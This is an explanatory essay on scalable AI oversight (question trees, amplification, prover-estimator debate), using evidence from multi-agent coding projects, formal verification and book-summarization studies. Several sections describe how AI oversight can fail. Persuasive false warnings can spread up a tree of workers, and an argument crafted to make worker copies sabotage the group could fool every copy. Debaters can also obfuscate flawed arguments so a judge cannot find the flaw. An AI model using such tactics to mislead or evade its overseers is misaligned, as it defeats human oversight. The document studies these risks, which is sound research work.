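This is the closest any of these projects came to factored problem solving, but the workers had advantages over those in a strict question tree. Each had a copy of all the code and could run it. Their reports included concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan, as well as the finished work. Planners could then revise the plan during the project.

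Cursor also found that too much checking could stop the work. It had one agent control the quality of everything the workers submitted, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, a single typo could stop the whole team while many agents tried to fix it. At its peak, the final system made about 1,000 changes an hour and tolerated a small, steady number of errors. Lin suggests having an agent regularly take a copy of the code and repair it before release. This approach is reasonable for a browser that Cursor never intended for outside users, but less so for work in which one undetected error could be disastrous.

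Many of the remaining failures came from the instructions. Cursor had assumed that the browser would be reasonably fast, but the agents balanced speed against other goals only after Cursor wrote down that expectation and enforced time limits. A vague instruction to implement web standards led agents to work on rarely used features. An early version of the browser had a design that could not be extended into a complete browser, and Lin blames the original specification for this. A poor instruction wastes far more work when hundreds of agents follow it than when one does.

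Cursor has since tried other large projects. The Decoder lists an imitation of Excel with 1.6 million lines of code and a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million, both unfinished at the time. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared older and newer teams of agents that had each built the database program SQLite from scratch. Better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Coordination overhead was therefore still worth reducing, but much of it came from how Cursor had organized the agents.

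### A million steps without an error

All these teams could tolerate mistakes along the way, but in a long calculation, one wrong step can ruin everything after it. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable and errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 percent. For a million steps, the chance is practically zero.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Previously, leading models could solve the puzzle reliably only with up to five or six disks.

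Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move. The agent received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new positions. Several agents answered independently, and the system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability *p*, which must be more than half, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

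1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error:

| Reliability of one answer | No voting | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

A small increase in the lead an answer needs to win the vote makes a large difference, and that lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on larger pieces would be much less efficient. An agent that is 99 percent reliable per step gets a 500-step piece completely right less than 1 percent of the time, so there would rarely be a correct answer to vote for.

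The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, with a required lead of three votes, and the system solved the puzzle perfectly. The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes, which was mostly but not entirely true. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded very long or wrongly formatted answers because they were more likely to be wrong. This reduced the number of steps where two agents were wrong.

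The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The positions of the disks contain everything the next agent needs to know, so no global context is lost. The strategy allows only one correct move at each point, so correct answers are identical and the system can count them. Most importantly, Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy and defined the steps. They distinguish carrying out a plan from the insight needed to find one, and their experiment tests only the first. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but they aimed to test whether language models could work reliably for that long.

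Voting would not have caught the missing wheelchair on the museum trip, because every voter would have received the same incomplete question.

Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let agents vote on how to divide a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

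### Which tasks gain from more agents?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of tasks. It tested 260 combinations of task, model and team type, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how often single agents succeeded and how two types of team compared with them. In an *independent* team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers without checking them. In a *coordinated* team, one agent assigned the work and checked the results.

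| Task | Success of one agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

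(The changes are relative, so financial analysis rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent with a coordinated team.)

Financial analysis divided well because one agent could read company filings while another read the news, and a coordinator could combine what they found. Planning in Minecraft didn't divide well. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to build, although only the third job was necessary. Two other types of team, in which agents could talk to each other, also did worse than one agent at this task. Adding agents generally didn't help when one agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

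Coordination also affected how errors spread. The rate at which agents overlooked information they had already established was 24.1 percent in independent teams and 8.3 percent in coordinated ones. Kim and colleagues also report that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in coordinated ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

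Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computation as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. This put teams at a disadvantage because each member had less to use. By comparison, the agents working on Navier–Stokes produced roughly 13 million tokens each. Kim and colleagues also used models from 2025 and at most nine agents, so their results are a better guide to which tasks divide well than to how large a team can usefully become.

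Wu and colleagues, whose AI version of Brooks's surgical team did more work but took longer, also tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications. On most of the applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents. This does not show that eight is the best size for a team, because tokens per agent doesn't measure quality, and the total number of tokens kept rising with team size. For example, if one agent uses 10,000 tokens and a team of eight uses 5,000 each, the team uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total.

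### What made success possible, and would an overseer have it?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. The successes so far do depend on conditions that many problems lack. The most important is an external check on the whole result, which allows a team to succeed even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right. Of 10,000 independent attempts, about ten will be right on average, and the chance that at least one is right is over 99.99 percent. A proof checker can then identify the correct ones.

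The check has to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly accepted 1 percent of bad proofs, about 100 bad ones would pass along with the ten good ones, so only about 9 percent of accepted proofs would be correct. More attempts would not improve the ratio. Carlini similarly warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

Some of an overseer's questions can be checked this way, such as whether a proof is valid. But an overseer most needs decomposition for questions that can't be, such as whether an AI system's plan would harm anyone. Even a perfect proof checker needs an exact statement to check. The Navier–Stokes problem has had one since 2000, but nobody has written an exact statement of what it means for a plan to be harmless.

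Agents also need to be able to retry pieces of the work. Programmers can undo a bad change, and the puzzle system could discard a confused answer and ask again. An overseer can easily do the same with most subquestions. But asking again corrects only random errors, and an overseer who has approved a harmful action may be unable to undo it.

Most of the successful teams had a shared record, which was code, a database or messages. The puzzle didn't need one, because each agent received the complete position. AI workers helping an overseer could also have a shared record, though they would no longer be working in isolation. The overseer could not read all of it. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 750 years without a break to read everything the agents wrote about Navier–Stokes.

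A known way to split the problem helped in most cases, but the browser shows that a team can sometimes succeed without one. Cursor's planners divided the work as they went, and they could recover from a bad division because they could run the program and revise their tasks. An overseer may know how to split a routine question, such as whether every payment in a company's accounts has a matching invoice. For an unfamiliar question, the overseer would have to discover the split too, usually without being able to test it by running a program.

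## Which causes of failure in software projects would also affect AI oversight?

The people who built OS/360 had careers to protect, needed training and could leave, whereas the workers in a question tree would be copies of one model, which don't resign or compete for promotion. Some AI safety researchers expect question trees to fail for the same reasons companies do, while others think most of those reasons don't apply to copies.

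### The case from real organizations

The skeptics' argument has three steps.

1. Companies have long had strong financial reasons to learn how to divide intellectual work.
2. They still divide most hard problems badly.
3. An oversight scheme has to divide a problem, then divide each of the resulting problems, and so on. It fails if even one of them resists.

Writing a business contract illustrates the second step. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write it. Skeptics expect an owner who is also a lawyer to write a better contract than the two would together, because neither can easily tell which parts of their own knowledge the other needs. An overseer and a more capable AI system are in a similar position, because the overseer knows the goal and the system has the skill to achieve it.

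Skeptics accept that some work divides well, as on an assembly line, and that 100 people can do more than one person can. But each of those people may understand a large part of the project. On a team designing electronic equipment, the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm, and someone has to know about both to see this. The success of large companies is therefore weak evidence that people can solve hard problems in ten-minute pieces.

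The second step rests mostly on people's experience at work, though the software studies support it for problems whose parts depend heavily on each other. The third step is too strong. An asker who notices a bad split can try another or give one worker a larger piece, and an overseer can reject a plan that nobody can evaluate. A problem that is hard to divide causes failure only if nobody notices or if the overseer can't do without the answer. But if the overseer rejects too many plans, developers may prefer a less cautious system that gets more done.

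### What amplification has to achieve

*Capability Amplification* (Christiano, 2016) calls a level of ability *reachable* if a chain of amplifications leads to it. Each amplification divides work among many copies of the previous system to build a better one. An *obstruction* is a boundary that this procedure can't cross, because no combination of copies of a system below it matches any system above it. A proven obstruction would set a definite limit on what the method can do.

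A concept slightly too complicated for any single worker to understand could be an obstruction. Suppose a group of workers who have never studied calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each works for only one day. If no worker can learn the theory in a day, they must write correct sentences about something none of them understands. Christiano considered this a hard problem that the usual ways of organizing people mostly don't address.

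Other abilities may be impossible to divide because people can use them only as a whole. A translator who learned French from thousands of examples may not be able to say what they learned. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano proposes dividing such tasks anyway and accepting worse results. No worker would read a whole sentence, and the group might eventually know no French and have to consult a dictionary. Christiano thinks this could be acceptable if the remaining workers are still *universal*, meaning that enough of them can together become arbitrarily capable by using outside information, but nobody knows whether they would be.

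The method can thus work even if many human skills are lost. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* lists a narrower requirement, that at least some human experts can reach arbitrarily high ability at the relevant tasks through repeated amplification. Amplification must also reliably preserve alignment. The narrower requirement answers part of the skeptics' third step, because a problem that is hard to divide matters only if the group needs to solve it.

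### Shared values and nearly free labor

A common reply to the skeptics is that, unlike employees, the workers in HCH (an idealized tree of copies of one person) share one set of values, and their labor costs almost nothing. Even some people who doubt HCH for other reasons find this reply plausible.

Economic theories of organizations often assume conflicting interests. For example, a company may employ an engineer instead of hiring a contractor for each job because contractors can exaggerate their costs. Many of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear if everyone wanted the same outcome. Cheap labor should also help, because a company can afford only so many people to keep its projects consistent, while a tree of AI workers can keep adding more.

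Skeptics answer that much of the difficulty comes from missing information. They emphasize *credit assignment*, working out how much each action contributed to a result. If the museum trip costs $200 more than expected, the asker can recheck the few answers in the tree. But in a tree with a million workers, finding the mistake may be hard even if everyone is honest.

Prices also help people who share a goal. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the residents of a shared house spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. They then let everyone decide for themselves but charged $1 for each microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. This greatly reduced the negotiations, even though the residents already trusted each other to be honest. The price let each person see how much their choices affected the others. Economists of the Austrian school have similarly described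 prices as a way of using knowledge scattered among many people.

Skeptics add that startups with about 20 employees often have coordination problems even when nearly everyone wants the company to succeed. One reply is that employees still have some incentive to claim credit, so we can't tell from companies how much of the problem would remain without that incentive. If what remains is the effort of working things out, free labor might solve it.

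The AI coding experiments support the skeptics on the first point. Copies of one model, which had no career incentives, still wrote code that didn't fit together, so coordination can fail even without conflicting interests. But those teams had limited computation, so the experiments don't show what nearly free labor could achieve.

Free labor could provide some of the missing coordination. A tree with 1,000 pieces could assign a separate worker to check each of the 499,500 pairs for conflicts, which no company could afford. If the pieces included the workers' notes, one of these workers would see that the museum's ticket price was for Wednesday and the bus price for Friday. Finding conflicts that appear only when three pieces are combined would take another 166 million workers. And no number of workers could think of the city's low-emission rule if none of them had heard of it or could look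 it up.

Using copies of one model has another advantage, which at least one prominent skeptic accepts. A company has to teach a new working method to every employee, so the amount of training grows with the number of people. Developers can teach the method to one model and then copy it, which makes much more elaborate methods practical. The copies could even spend 99 percent of their time looking for mistakes. However, the workers in the tree would also have to divide up and carry out that extra checking, which may be as hard as the original problem.

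Size alone is a poor reason for optimism about factored problem solving, because companies' coordination problems usually get worse as they grow. Defenders also sometimes cite size because a large enough tree of workers could use strategies unavailable to any company. If each worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree with about 2<sup>100</sup> workers, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>.

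### Persuasive messages

In a very large tree, persuasive messages may also spread whether or not they are true, and this problem may get worse as the tree grows. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, the asker passes it up, and the next asker may do the same, so the messages that people most want to pass on travel furthest.

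In Ought's imagined tree, a million workers at the bottom report to 10,000 askers, who report to 100 more, who report to one person. Suppose one in 10,000 of the bottom workers adds a false warning, which makes 100 warnings, of which 90 are dull and 10 are gripping. Each asker passes on a dull warning 10 percent of the time and a gripping one 80 percent of the time. On average, 0.9 dull warnings and 6.4 gripping ones get through both levels of askers. The gripping share of false warnings therefore rises from 10 percent at the bottom to 88 percent at the top.

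This can happen even if everyone means well. People also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, and others may pass an answer further along if they see no weaknesses in it. Defenders hope to train a model that tries only to do its task and lacks such habits, but they acknowledge that training it may be the hardest part. Even with such a model, askers would have to choose which messages to pass on.

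Christiano lists the same risk, that a group may favor patterns of behavior that spread well and then turn harmful. He thinks it is probably solvable, but says researchers lack the tools to analyze it. Checking messages before passing them on would change which messages spread through the tree. If askers could test most claims by experiment, true messages would have an advantage, and some skeptics say this would make them much more optimistic.

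A simpler defense is to restrict the form of the answers. An asker who wants to know the number of buses can choose to accept only a number. But then a worker who does think of the wheelchair can't mention it. Cursor's planners benefited when their workers reported unexpected problems, but the same kind of report could also contain persuasive false warnings.

### How much should one worker tell another?

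Short messages also defend against deliberate attacks, by which Christiano means messages that make a worker stop cooperating. If one worker in a million misbehaves at random, others can outvote that worker. But a clever argument that persuades one worker to sabotage the group would also persuade ten copies of that worker, so a vote wouldn't help. The hope is to divide every question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack.

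*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes two versions of the overseer. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much as that time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer can read only messages from a set small enough that people can test it for attacks, though it can pass longer material to other workers without reading it.

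Christiano estimates how large a set of messages people could test. Someone who writes a message every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. If they deliberately look for attacks, they might find ten to 1,000 times as many as they would by chance, which would make their testing equivalent to trying 20 million to two billion random messages. Christiano would feel fairly safe with a set of 10<sup>8</sup> messages (100 million) and quite unsafe with 10<sup>30</sup>.

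Saunders calculates that these sets correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. The question "How many 50-seat buses does it take to carry 99 people?" has 11 words, so it is slightly over the safer limit even without mentioning the wheelchair.

In Christiano's theory, the pieces of a question that are safer to hand out also give workers less context. The theory measures a question's complexity by how rarely it would come up under a particular way of choosing questions at random. A piece is simpler than the original question if it could have come from many different questions. If workers split each question into 16 pieces, someone who sees one piece should have no more than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original, though Christiano expected to find a better definition. The question about buses looks safe because it could come from thousands of different plans, but for the same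 reason the worker can't know that this plan includes a wheelchair.

Software projects suffer when workers know too little about the wider task. Longer questions would reduce this risk but would help an attacker, who benefits when workers read too much. Very short questions may also make attacks harder to recognize if each worker sees only a harmless-looking fragment.

Saunders proposes a useful test of whether short messages would be enough. There are only finitely many short messages, so people could replace the worker with a giant table that lists the worker's response to each one. A low-bandwidth overseer can therefore do only what many copies of such a table could do together. People first have to work out explicitly how the table's simple responses combine into good reasoning, which makes the method less like learning to reason as people do.

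There is slight evidence that this can work. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of three informal rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what an image showed. A debater might say it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then support this with claims about smaller and smaller details until the judge could check a single pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But recognizing a cat in a picture doesn't require much knowledge of a wider project.

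### When is a short answer enough?

One proposed rule for dividing a problem, which resembles Parnas's information hiding, is to choose pieces that hide a lot of complexity. A worker helping to plan a museum trip might spend an hour reading parking rules and report only "Buses can stop outside the museum," which the asker can use without learning the rules. A worker told to think about the trip for an hour might instead return with a dozen loosely connected ideas, and the asker would have to understand them all.

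The rule explains why dividing work can save so much effort. If three teams build separate parts of a program and need only short descriptions of each other's parts, each team's job is only slightly harder than building its part alone. But developers seldom know in advance how large the parts will be or how short the descriptions can be. Work on one part can also make another part easier to build. A team writing the Android version of an app can copy design decisions from the iPhone team, so hiding the iPhone team's work makes the Android team's job harder.

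The comparison with software also leaves out an advantage of question trees. The asker can use an answer immediately, whereas somebody still has to write the code after describing how a program should behave.

Short answers are useful only if the missing details don't matter. To know that a short answer is enough, the asker needs some understanding of what it leaves out.

### Copies agree when they are right and when they are wrong

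Copies of one model may need less explanation than strangers because they tend to fill gaps the same way. The Mars Climate Orbiter would probably not have been lost if its programmers had all assumed metric units. But shared assumptions also make mistakes harder to notice, because two workers who make the same mistake produce answers that fit together.

Suppose one worker prices the tickets and another prices the buses. The asker wants both prices to include tax, but neither question mentions it. Two people who each guess at random whether to include tax will disagree half the time. If two copies of a model each make its usual assumption 95 percent of the time, independently of each other, they will disagree 9.5 percent of the time.

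| Workers | Both right | Answers don't match | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing at random | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Two copies whose usual assumption is right | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| Two copies whose usual assumption is wrong | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |

Copies of the same AI model disagree much less often than people on a software team do. Their shared assumption saves a lot of explanation when it is right, but when it is wrong, the asker will probably see two consistent answers and miss the mistake. Ariane 5's backup unit was useless for a similar reason, since it ran the same software as the main unit and failed from the same error.

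Developers could use different models to check each other, which would reveal some of the mistakes that copies of one model share but also bring back some of the mismatches. This would catch shared mistakes only if the models miss different things. Copies of the same model don't always agree either, even on small details. The coding agents, for example, chose different names for the same variable.

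### Which causes remain?

The table compares an ordinary software project with a strict question tree whose workers are copies of one model. It assumes the model is cooperative, which an overseer may need to establish.

| Cause of failure | Effect of using copies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | Mostly disappears | Copies don't compete for pay, promotion or credit. |
| Scarce experts | Shrinks | Developers can copy an expert, but only if one exists. |
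| Turnover | May worsen | Nobody resigns, but every worker is new to the project. |
| Slow communication | Shrinks | Replies take seconds, but workers can't question the asker. |
| Unwritten assumptions | Remains | Copies share habits, but not facts that only one of them has seen. |
| A bad first split | Shrinks if someone notices it | Asking new questions is cheap, but the mistake is no easier to see. |
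| Global properties | Remains | No single piece contains them. |
| Persuasive false messages | Worsens | More messages compete, and one message can fool every copy. |

Copying experts would have helped the large projects of the 1980s that depended on one or two people who understood the application, because everyone with a question could have had their own copy to ask. But those people had often spent years learning about one particular system. A new system may have no expert to copy, and a worker can't become one in a 15-minute turn.

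Turnover would affect AI oversight only in part. Naur thought that a program died when the team that understood it broke up, and the team in a strict question tree breaks up after every question. The workers keep what the model learned in training, and in iterated amplification each new model also learns from answers that its predecessors helped to produce. The workers near the top of the tree could therefore be much more capable than the ones the process started with. But they don't learn from training what another worker has just discovered about the current project.

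Global properties may be the most serious of the remaining causes, because cooperation can itself be a global property. In Christiano's example, a group first asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behavior would best satisfy the answer. Each question seems innocent, but together they can produce a system that single-mindedly pursues an imperfect description of the user's values, even though every worker was trying to help. Whoever writes the questions has to know that this combination is dangerous, and Christiano considers understanding such cases an important unsolved problem.

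### What evidence would favor each side?

The original relay experiment doesn't distinguish the two views well, because its poor results surprised neither side. Before anyone had played, one researcher who is relatively hopeful about these schemes predicted that ten-minute turns would make one hard puzzle take more than 50 times as long. The researcher also expected easier puzzles to go better and thought players would benefit from agreeing on a method in advance.

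A better test would use tasks that one AI agent can solve alone and whose results can be checked externally. Researchers would limit each worker to reading a few hundred words, let the tree of workers decide how to divide each task, and increase the number of workers from 100 to 10,000 and then to a million. If the tree's success rate kept rising toward the single agent's, that would support the view that companies fail largely because labor is expensive. If it leveled off far below the single agent's, that would support the skeptics. Repeating the test with much longer messages would show whether missing context caused the shortfall.

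Researchers could test the worry about persuasive messages by planting false warnings at the bottom of trees of different depths. The worry would be justified if the most gripping warnings reached the top more often than accurate but dull ones, and if the problem grew with the size of the tree. It would be much less serious if ordinary checking removed most false warnings at each level.

Writing the physics textbook would be a harder test. Researchers could choose a theory that none of the workers had learned in training, give each worker one short turn, and ask physicists to judge the result. One good textbook would show that a group can explain a theory that none of its members understands. A failure would be less informative, because a better way of dividing the work might still succeed.

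## Can a system be checked piece by piece?

The best reply to the comparison with software projects is that most of the evidence from software concerns people who had to produce something, whereas an overseer only has to judge it. An overseer can judge a museum plan without having to invent one, and a single fault is enough to reject it. Approval is harder to divide, because the overseer has to know that every piece is right and that the pieces fit together.

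### Proving each part on assumptions about the rest

Computer scientists can check a system in parts using an exact method called *assume–guarantee reasoning*. For each part, they prove a statement of the form "if the rest of the system does this, the part will do that." They then show that the parts meet each other's conditions.

Suppose two programs plan the museum trip, and each comes with a proof.

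- **Registration program:** If the teachers enter every traveler once, the number it sends is the number of people traveling.
- **Bus program:** If the number it receives is the number of people traveling, it orders enough seats.

The registration program guarantees exactly what the bus program assumes, so the two proofs together show that everyone will have a seat if the teachers enter every traveler once. Nobody has to read both programs to know this. But suppose the registration program is instead proved to send the number of *children*. Both proofs are still valid, but the first no longer establishes what the second assumes. If 90 children and 9 adults are traveling on 46-seat buses, the bus program receives "90" and orders two buses, which have 92 seats for 99 people.

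Each program's guarantee can also depend on the other's, and this circular reasoning is sometimes valid. Suppose the programs send a passenger number back and forth, and each provably never sends a number above 99 as long as every number it has received was 99 or less. No message can be the first to exceed 99, so none ever does. This works because each guarantee depends only on earlier messages. Now suppose each program is guaranteed to confirm its booking once the other has confirmed. Both programs could meet this guarantee while waiting for each other forever, so the proofs don't show that the school will ever get a booking.

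Piecewise checking can therefore be sound, but someone has to compare the parts' assumptions as well as check each part. Some assumptions are also about the outside world, such as that the teachers entered everyone, and no proof about the two programs can show that these are true.

### Bugs outside the proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct with the help of a computer. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data on several machines so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep these copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement.

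| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive all at once, and crashed when one didn't. |
| Specification | 2 | A version of IronFleet that could carry out the same request twice still passed verification. |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, another tool reported that the code had passed. |
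| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching, and looked specifically for protocol bugs. By contrast, developers confirmed 12 protocol bugs in a single year in four widely used, unverified systems. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

The bugs arose mostly where a proof depended on something outside it. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed a reliable network, but the code around it sent messages by a method that could lose or duplicate them. If an old message arrived twice, it could overwrite newer data, and a user might then see a reply to a message that had vanished. Another bug crashed a Verdi server when it ran out of memory running a function generated from verified code. The proof covered what the function computed but not how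 much memory it needed.

This is partly good news for an overseer. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, so the proofs showed where testing would be most useful. Fonseca and colleagues' tests for these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. However, tests can't settle what a system is supposed to do. IronFleet's developers confirmed that their specification allowed repeated requests but didn't consider this a bug, because they understood the promised guarantee differently.

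AI can now write many of the proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) found success rates from 17 to 94 percent, depending on the model, on a set of tasks from real systems. This makes it easier to prove that each part meets its specification.

Less formal checks lack the safeguard of a proof checker. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) had AI models use plain-language summaries of a program's parts to look for memory errors. Compared with a method that doesn't divide the analysis, this reduced the number of wrong verdicts on one group of 1,711 test programs from 153 to 96 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 311 to 208 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but increased it from 107 to 168 with a smaller Qwen model. These figures are provisional because the paper describes the runs as unfinished. The paper also says that if a summary leaves out a condition, later steps can amplify the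 error instead of correcting it.

### Accidents without a faulty part

In Fonseca's examples, something usually failed to behave as another part required. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can also happen when every component works as specified. She says a single component can be reliable, but safety is a property of the whole system that depends on how the components interact and on the conditions in which people use them.

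One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in December 1999. Most likely, the legs jolted as they unfolded, their sensors briefly signaled a landing, and the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 meters above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals. The software followed its written requirements, but these didn't include ignoring a signal that came too early.

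An overseer who compared each component with its specification would have approved both the sensors and the software. Assume–guarantee reasoning could have caught the problem, but only if someone had written down that the software depended on the sensors sending no signal until landing. Leveson therefore recommends starting from the accidents that must not happen and working out what could lead to them, instead of starting from the parts. That analysis can also be divided, but someone has to understand the whole system well enough to begin it.

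### What human reviewers find

Programmers routinely judge work they didn't produce, because many teams require a colleague to review each change to the code. Bacchelli and Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

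Forty-four percent of the programmers chose finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than chose any other reason. But only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small errors of logic, such as a case the author had overlooked. Just six of the 570 comments pointed out a high-level defect. The largest category, at 29 percent, was suggestions for improvement, such as making the code more readable or deleting unused lines.

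The main obstacle for reviewers was understanding the change. One tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time," and questions and answers about what a change meant were the second most common kind of comment. In the survey, 91 percent of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. Reviewers who didn't know the files tended to look for obvious mistakes. To learn more, they read the description, ran the code, sent emails or went to talk to the author.

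The study doesn't show how many defects reviewers missed. Bacchelli and Bird considered that some changes may have had none, but the interviews led them to blame poor understanding instead. Reviews also had other benefits, such as spreading knowledge of the code through the team. But the results suggest that judging a change often requires much of the context needed to make it. A worker in a question tree would have less context than these reviewers, who could open any file and ask the author questions.

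### Judging summaries of books nobody had read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) deliberately gave judges very little context in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an early trial of decomposition-based oversight. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program divided each book into pieces, about 200 on average. The model summarized each piece, then groups of summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. It also saw earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context about the story so far.

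People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, either a short passage or a set of other summaries. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, so the full task took over 50 times as long as one of these smaller ones.

Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for the models to have seen them. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' on a scale of 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. Some of the summaries written by people got the same scores, but on average the model's scored much lower.

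Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step. Small errors accumulated from step to step, and the judges of the higher steps couldn't see them because they had only the lower summaries for comparison. Many of the final summaries read like lists of events instead of a connected story.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model summarized this as a proposal of marriage, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. A judge who saw only that passage might well have accepted the summary. Summarizing piece by piece could also lose a clue that matters only at the end of a mystery, or a resentment that builds up through details too small to mention in any chapter's summary.

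Some of these problems came from the design. Wu and colleagues considered letting judges consult the original book when a summary seemed confusing, but decided against it because of the models' short context and the extra complexity. More training on the higher levels didn't help, and they couldn't fully explain why. The trial shows that people can usefully train a model on work they haven't read in full, but that approving every step doesn't ensure that they would approve the result.

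Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split up the task of summarizing it. An overseer who hasn't read the book still has to check whether the summary is right.

### Checking only the disputed path

Debate offers a way to check a system without approving every piece, because the judge checks only the point on which the two sides finally disagree. If each claim depends on ten others and this continues for six levels, the bottom level has a million claims, but the two sides reach the one they dispute in six steps.

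*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from code review. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another says one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function's steps to defend it. The second disputes a step that uses a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program runs with a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

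This works if the opponent can find the flaw, as Bob could in the debate about counting primes. But sometimes both sides know that an argument contains a flaw and neither can find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a very large number is prime. Alice claims that it is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both know from a quick test that it has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If only one is false, Bob has a 10 percent chance of guessing it, and then Alice divides that range into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has guessed right every time is one in a million.

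The judge can't trust an argument just because the opponent fails to find a flaw, since the argument may be obfuscated. But if the judge rejects every such argument, the sound ones will be rejected too. This problem arose unprompted in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check, but then debate no longer saves much work.

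### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but he doesn't have to locate a flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Alice's reward depends on how wrong the estimate turns out to be, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

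Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low and Alice gains little. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to at most 1 point. Alice can no longer win just because Bob doesn't know where the flaw is.

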